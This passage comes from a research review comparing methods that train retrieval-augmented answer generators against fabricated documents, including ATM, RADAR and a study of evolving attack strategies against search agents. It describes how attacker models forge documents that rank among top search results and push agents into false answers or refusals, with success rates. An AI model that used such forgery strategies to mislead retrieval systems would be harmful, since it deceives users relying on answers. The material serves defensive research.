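| Qwen3 4B | Benchmark | 67.6% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Benchmark | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Benchmark | 64.1% | 69.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | GPT-5.3 Instant | 58.8% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GPT-5.3 Instant | 65.9% | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | GPT-5.3 Instant | 64.9% | 66.5% | 69.6% |

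RADAR beat the better of the two controls in all six comparisons, by 2.8 to 5.7 points. It also kept its lead against documents fabricated by GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model that was not used in training. This is the best evidence so far that training with an adaptive attacker can help an answer generator resist attackers it did not train with.

RADAR's gains may be partly noise, because Ma and colleagues didn't repeat any run with a different random seed. In one test they removed the criticism and the examples, leaving only the weight updates. Five single-example updates should hardly change a model, so the detector should have scored about the same as with a fixed writer. Instead it scored 4.9 points lower with Qwen, 4.2 higher with Gemma and 1.3 higher with Phi. These differences are about as large as RADAR's gains. Still, RADAR won all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be pure luck.

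The second reason is that RADAR's writer also received retrieved news articles as models of style. Ma and colleagues don't mention whether the fixed writer had them. RADAR without these articles averaged 69.8% across the benchmark's three writers, and the fixed writer with five rounds averaged 69.9%. If the fixed writer also worked without retrieved articles, these two scores are the like-for-like comparison, and they show no gain from adapting the writer.

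Even a clean result from RADAR would only partly apply to answer generators. RADAR's detector has to label one article as real or fake, while ATM's generator has to find the right answer among ten documents. A generator could get better at that without being able to tell which documents are false.

### ATM on newer models

ATM's figures come from Llama 2, which is now three years old. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ATM with other methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The comparison used the top five retrieved documents without fabrications, so it measures how ATM handles ordinary search results. The table shows average subspan match over three question sets and two retrievers.

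| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| RetRobust | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| RAAT | 47.5% | 47.9% |
| ATM | 48.8% | 49.2% |

With the same base model for every method, ATM did better than RetRobust and RAAT, but it gained only 3.2 points over the untrained model with Llama 3 and 1.2 with Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues' own method scored higher than ATM, with at least 52.3% on Llama 3 and 50.3% on Qwen3.

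Their method deals with a different weakness. They found that reordering the same five documents can change a model's answer, even when the document with the gold answer stays first. To train against this, they run the model on all 120 orders, group the runs by the model's internal state, and take one answer from each group. They then train the model with DPO to prefer the right answer. ATM's shuffle has a similar aim but gives the generator only one random order per question in each round. On clean lists, some of ATM's benefit may come from the shuffle rather than the fabrications.

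Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that stronger models need less of this kind of training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in several ways and averaged exact match over four question sets. One of the more complicated methods, IRM, penalises a model whose performance varies with the quality of its documents. On Llama 2, IRM scored 46.7%, 5 points better than simply fine-tuning with the top search result in the prompt. On Llama 3, IRM scored 46.9% and the simple method scored 49.2%. RAAT's adversarial loss scored below the simple method on both models, by 1 point on Llama 2 and almost 5 on Llama 3.

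So ATM's 8-point gain on Llama 2 would probably shrink on a newer model if the documents were merely irrelevant or badly ranked. That inference doesn't extend to fabrications, which neither study added to its test documents. Newer models are better at ignoring useless text, but there is recent evidence that even much stronger models are still misled by convincing fabrications.

### Adaptive fabrications against search agents

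Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested search agents built on five models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Qwen-Turbo). Each agent answered 100 questions from each of three sets of questions that require several searches. For every question, an attacking model chose one of up to ten written strategies and used it to write a forged document with a wrong answer. The forgery had to resemble the search query closely enough to rank among the top five results.

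Over three rounds, a language model compared the attacks that worked with those that failed and rewrote the attack strategies. Neither the attacker's nor the agent's weights changed. The agent's defence is a list of known attack strategies in its instructions, so the experiment shows how the attack develops but not what a retrained generator would learn from it.

A judge model read each agent's reasoning and sorted the result into one of four classes. In direct adoption, the agent uses the forgery as evidence. In what Wang and colleagues call cognitive paralysis, the agent notices a contradiction, can't resolve it and refuses to answer. The attack fails in the other two classes, refuted and neutral. An answer counts as accurate only if it is correct and the attack failed. Two people who labelled 100 of the cases agreed with the judge on 96 and 97.

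Wang and colleagues compared their evolving strategies with two static attacks. One replaces a name or fact in a real document with a false one, and the other, AuthChain, tailors a document to the question but gets no feedback. The table shows averages over the fifteen combinations of model and question set.

| Attack | Agent's instructions | Accurate | Adopted the forgery | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
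| None | Standard | 82% | – | – |
| Swapped facts | Standard | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| Swapped facts | Updated | 68% | 8% | 10% |
| AuthChain | Standard | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain | Updated | 56% | 24% | 14% |
| Evolving strategies, round 1 | Standard | 20% | 27% | 48% |
| Evolving strategies, round 1 | Updated | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| Evolving strategies, round 3 | Updated | 29% | 17% | 48% |

The evolving strategies lowered accuracy much more than the static attacks, but mostly by making the agents refuse. AuthChain, a static attack, was nearly twice as likely as the evolving strategies to make an agent with standard instructions adopt a false claim. For most users a false answer is worse than a refusal, so by that standard AuthChain was more dangerous. The instructions also required agents to answer strictly from the retrieved documents, which probably increased refusals because the agents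 couldn't use their memory to settle contradictions.

Without any search results, Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory, but its accuracy under the first-round attack was 20%.

Updating the instructions helped GLM-5.1 far more than the other four models. GLM-5.1's average accuracy in round 1 rose from 18% to 63%, while the average of the other four rose from 20% to 25%. A developer who tested this defence only on GLM-5.1 would greatly overestimate how much it helps other models.

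It is less clear how much evolving the strategies added. When Wang and colleagues froze the pool before the first round, accuracy in four tests was between 22% and 38%. It was 3 to 10 points lower with evolving strategies, but the frozen pool had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. In another experiment they kept the defence fixed while the strategies evolved, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points between rounds 1 and 3 in all seven tests. With only 100 questions per test, chance can move a single score by about 4 points, but the falls are consistent.

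ATM's scores could hide a similar pattern because subspan match counts a refusal and a false answer as the same failure. Sorting ATM's errors into Wang and colleagues' classes would show whether co-training makes the generator less likely to be misled by fabrications or only less likely to refuse to answer.

### Whether the extra compute is worthwhile

Zhu and colleagues don't report ATM's training time in hours. In the earlier example with 100,000 questions, co-training requires writing a million more fabrications than a static set does. At perhaps 170 tokens each, that is roughly 170 million extra tokens, plus the scoring and the attacker's updates.

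A developer could use the same writing budget for static fabrications from three different models. This would give the generator more varied styles than a single attacker does, without any scoring or attacker training. No published work seems to have compared co-training with this approach.

A static set can also include fabrications of graded difficulty. *DACL-RAG* (2025) rewrites supporting documents and counterfactual passages at several levels of difficulty, then fine-tunes the generator in stages, from easiest to hardest. The difficulty rises during training, as it is supposed to with ATM's improving attacker, but the levels are set in advance and can't adapt to the generator's errors.

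The best evidence on whether that order matters comes from experiments with irrelevant documents. *RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions and cite the passages it relied on. Every prompt included all the supporting documents, and its difficulty depended on how many irrelevant documents were added. The table shows a combined F1 score for answers and citations on test prompts with many irrelevant documents.

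| Training prompts | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.6 | 25.6 | 44.0 |
| Hardest level only | 69.8 | 46.2 | 72.3 |
| Gradual rise from easiest to hardest | 73.3 | 51.1 | 75.4 |
| Half at the easiest level, then half at the hardest | 74.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 |

Including easy prompts improved the results on all three sets, by 1 to 8 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learns citation more quickly when it doesn't also have to search for the right passages. But raising the difficulty gradually worked better than raising it suddenly on only one of the three sets, and they conclude that their experiments don't clearly support ordering the prompts by difficulty.

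If this also holds for fabrications, mixing easy and hard documents in a static set matters more than ordering them. That would weaken one argument for co-training, that the attacker improves in step with the generator. However, fabrications may behave differently, because an irrelevant passage doesn't support a wrong answer.

Static training also takes modest resources. Huang and colleagues used about 5,000 questions from each set and eight data-centre GPUs, compared with sixteen for ATM. The comparison is rough because their model wrote seven answers to every question during reinforcement learning, while ATM's generator writes none during training.

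Adapting the attacker through its prompt takes less compute than DPO. In RADAR, the main extra work is writing one critique for each fake that the detector catches, and the writer's five weight updates take almost no compute. Wang and colleagues' evolving strategies took more, about 100 million tokens for each combination of model and question set, though most of these were search results that the agents read. A strategy pool can then supply fabrications for any number of new questions. Wang and colleagues kept the pool varied with a rule against near-duplicate strategies. Without the rule, the average overlap between strategies was about twice as high.

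These lower-compute methods make the missing control more important, because a developer needs to know whether training the attacker's weights adds anything to them. The control would take less compute than ATM. A frozen Mistral would write as many fabrications as the trained one, but nobody would need to score them or update the attacker.
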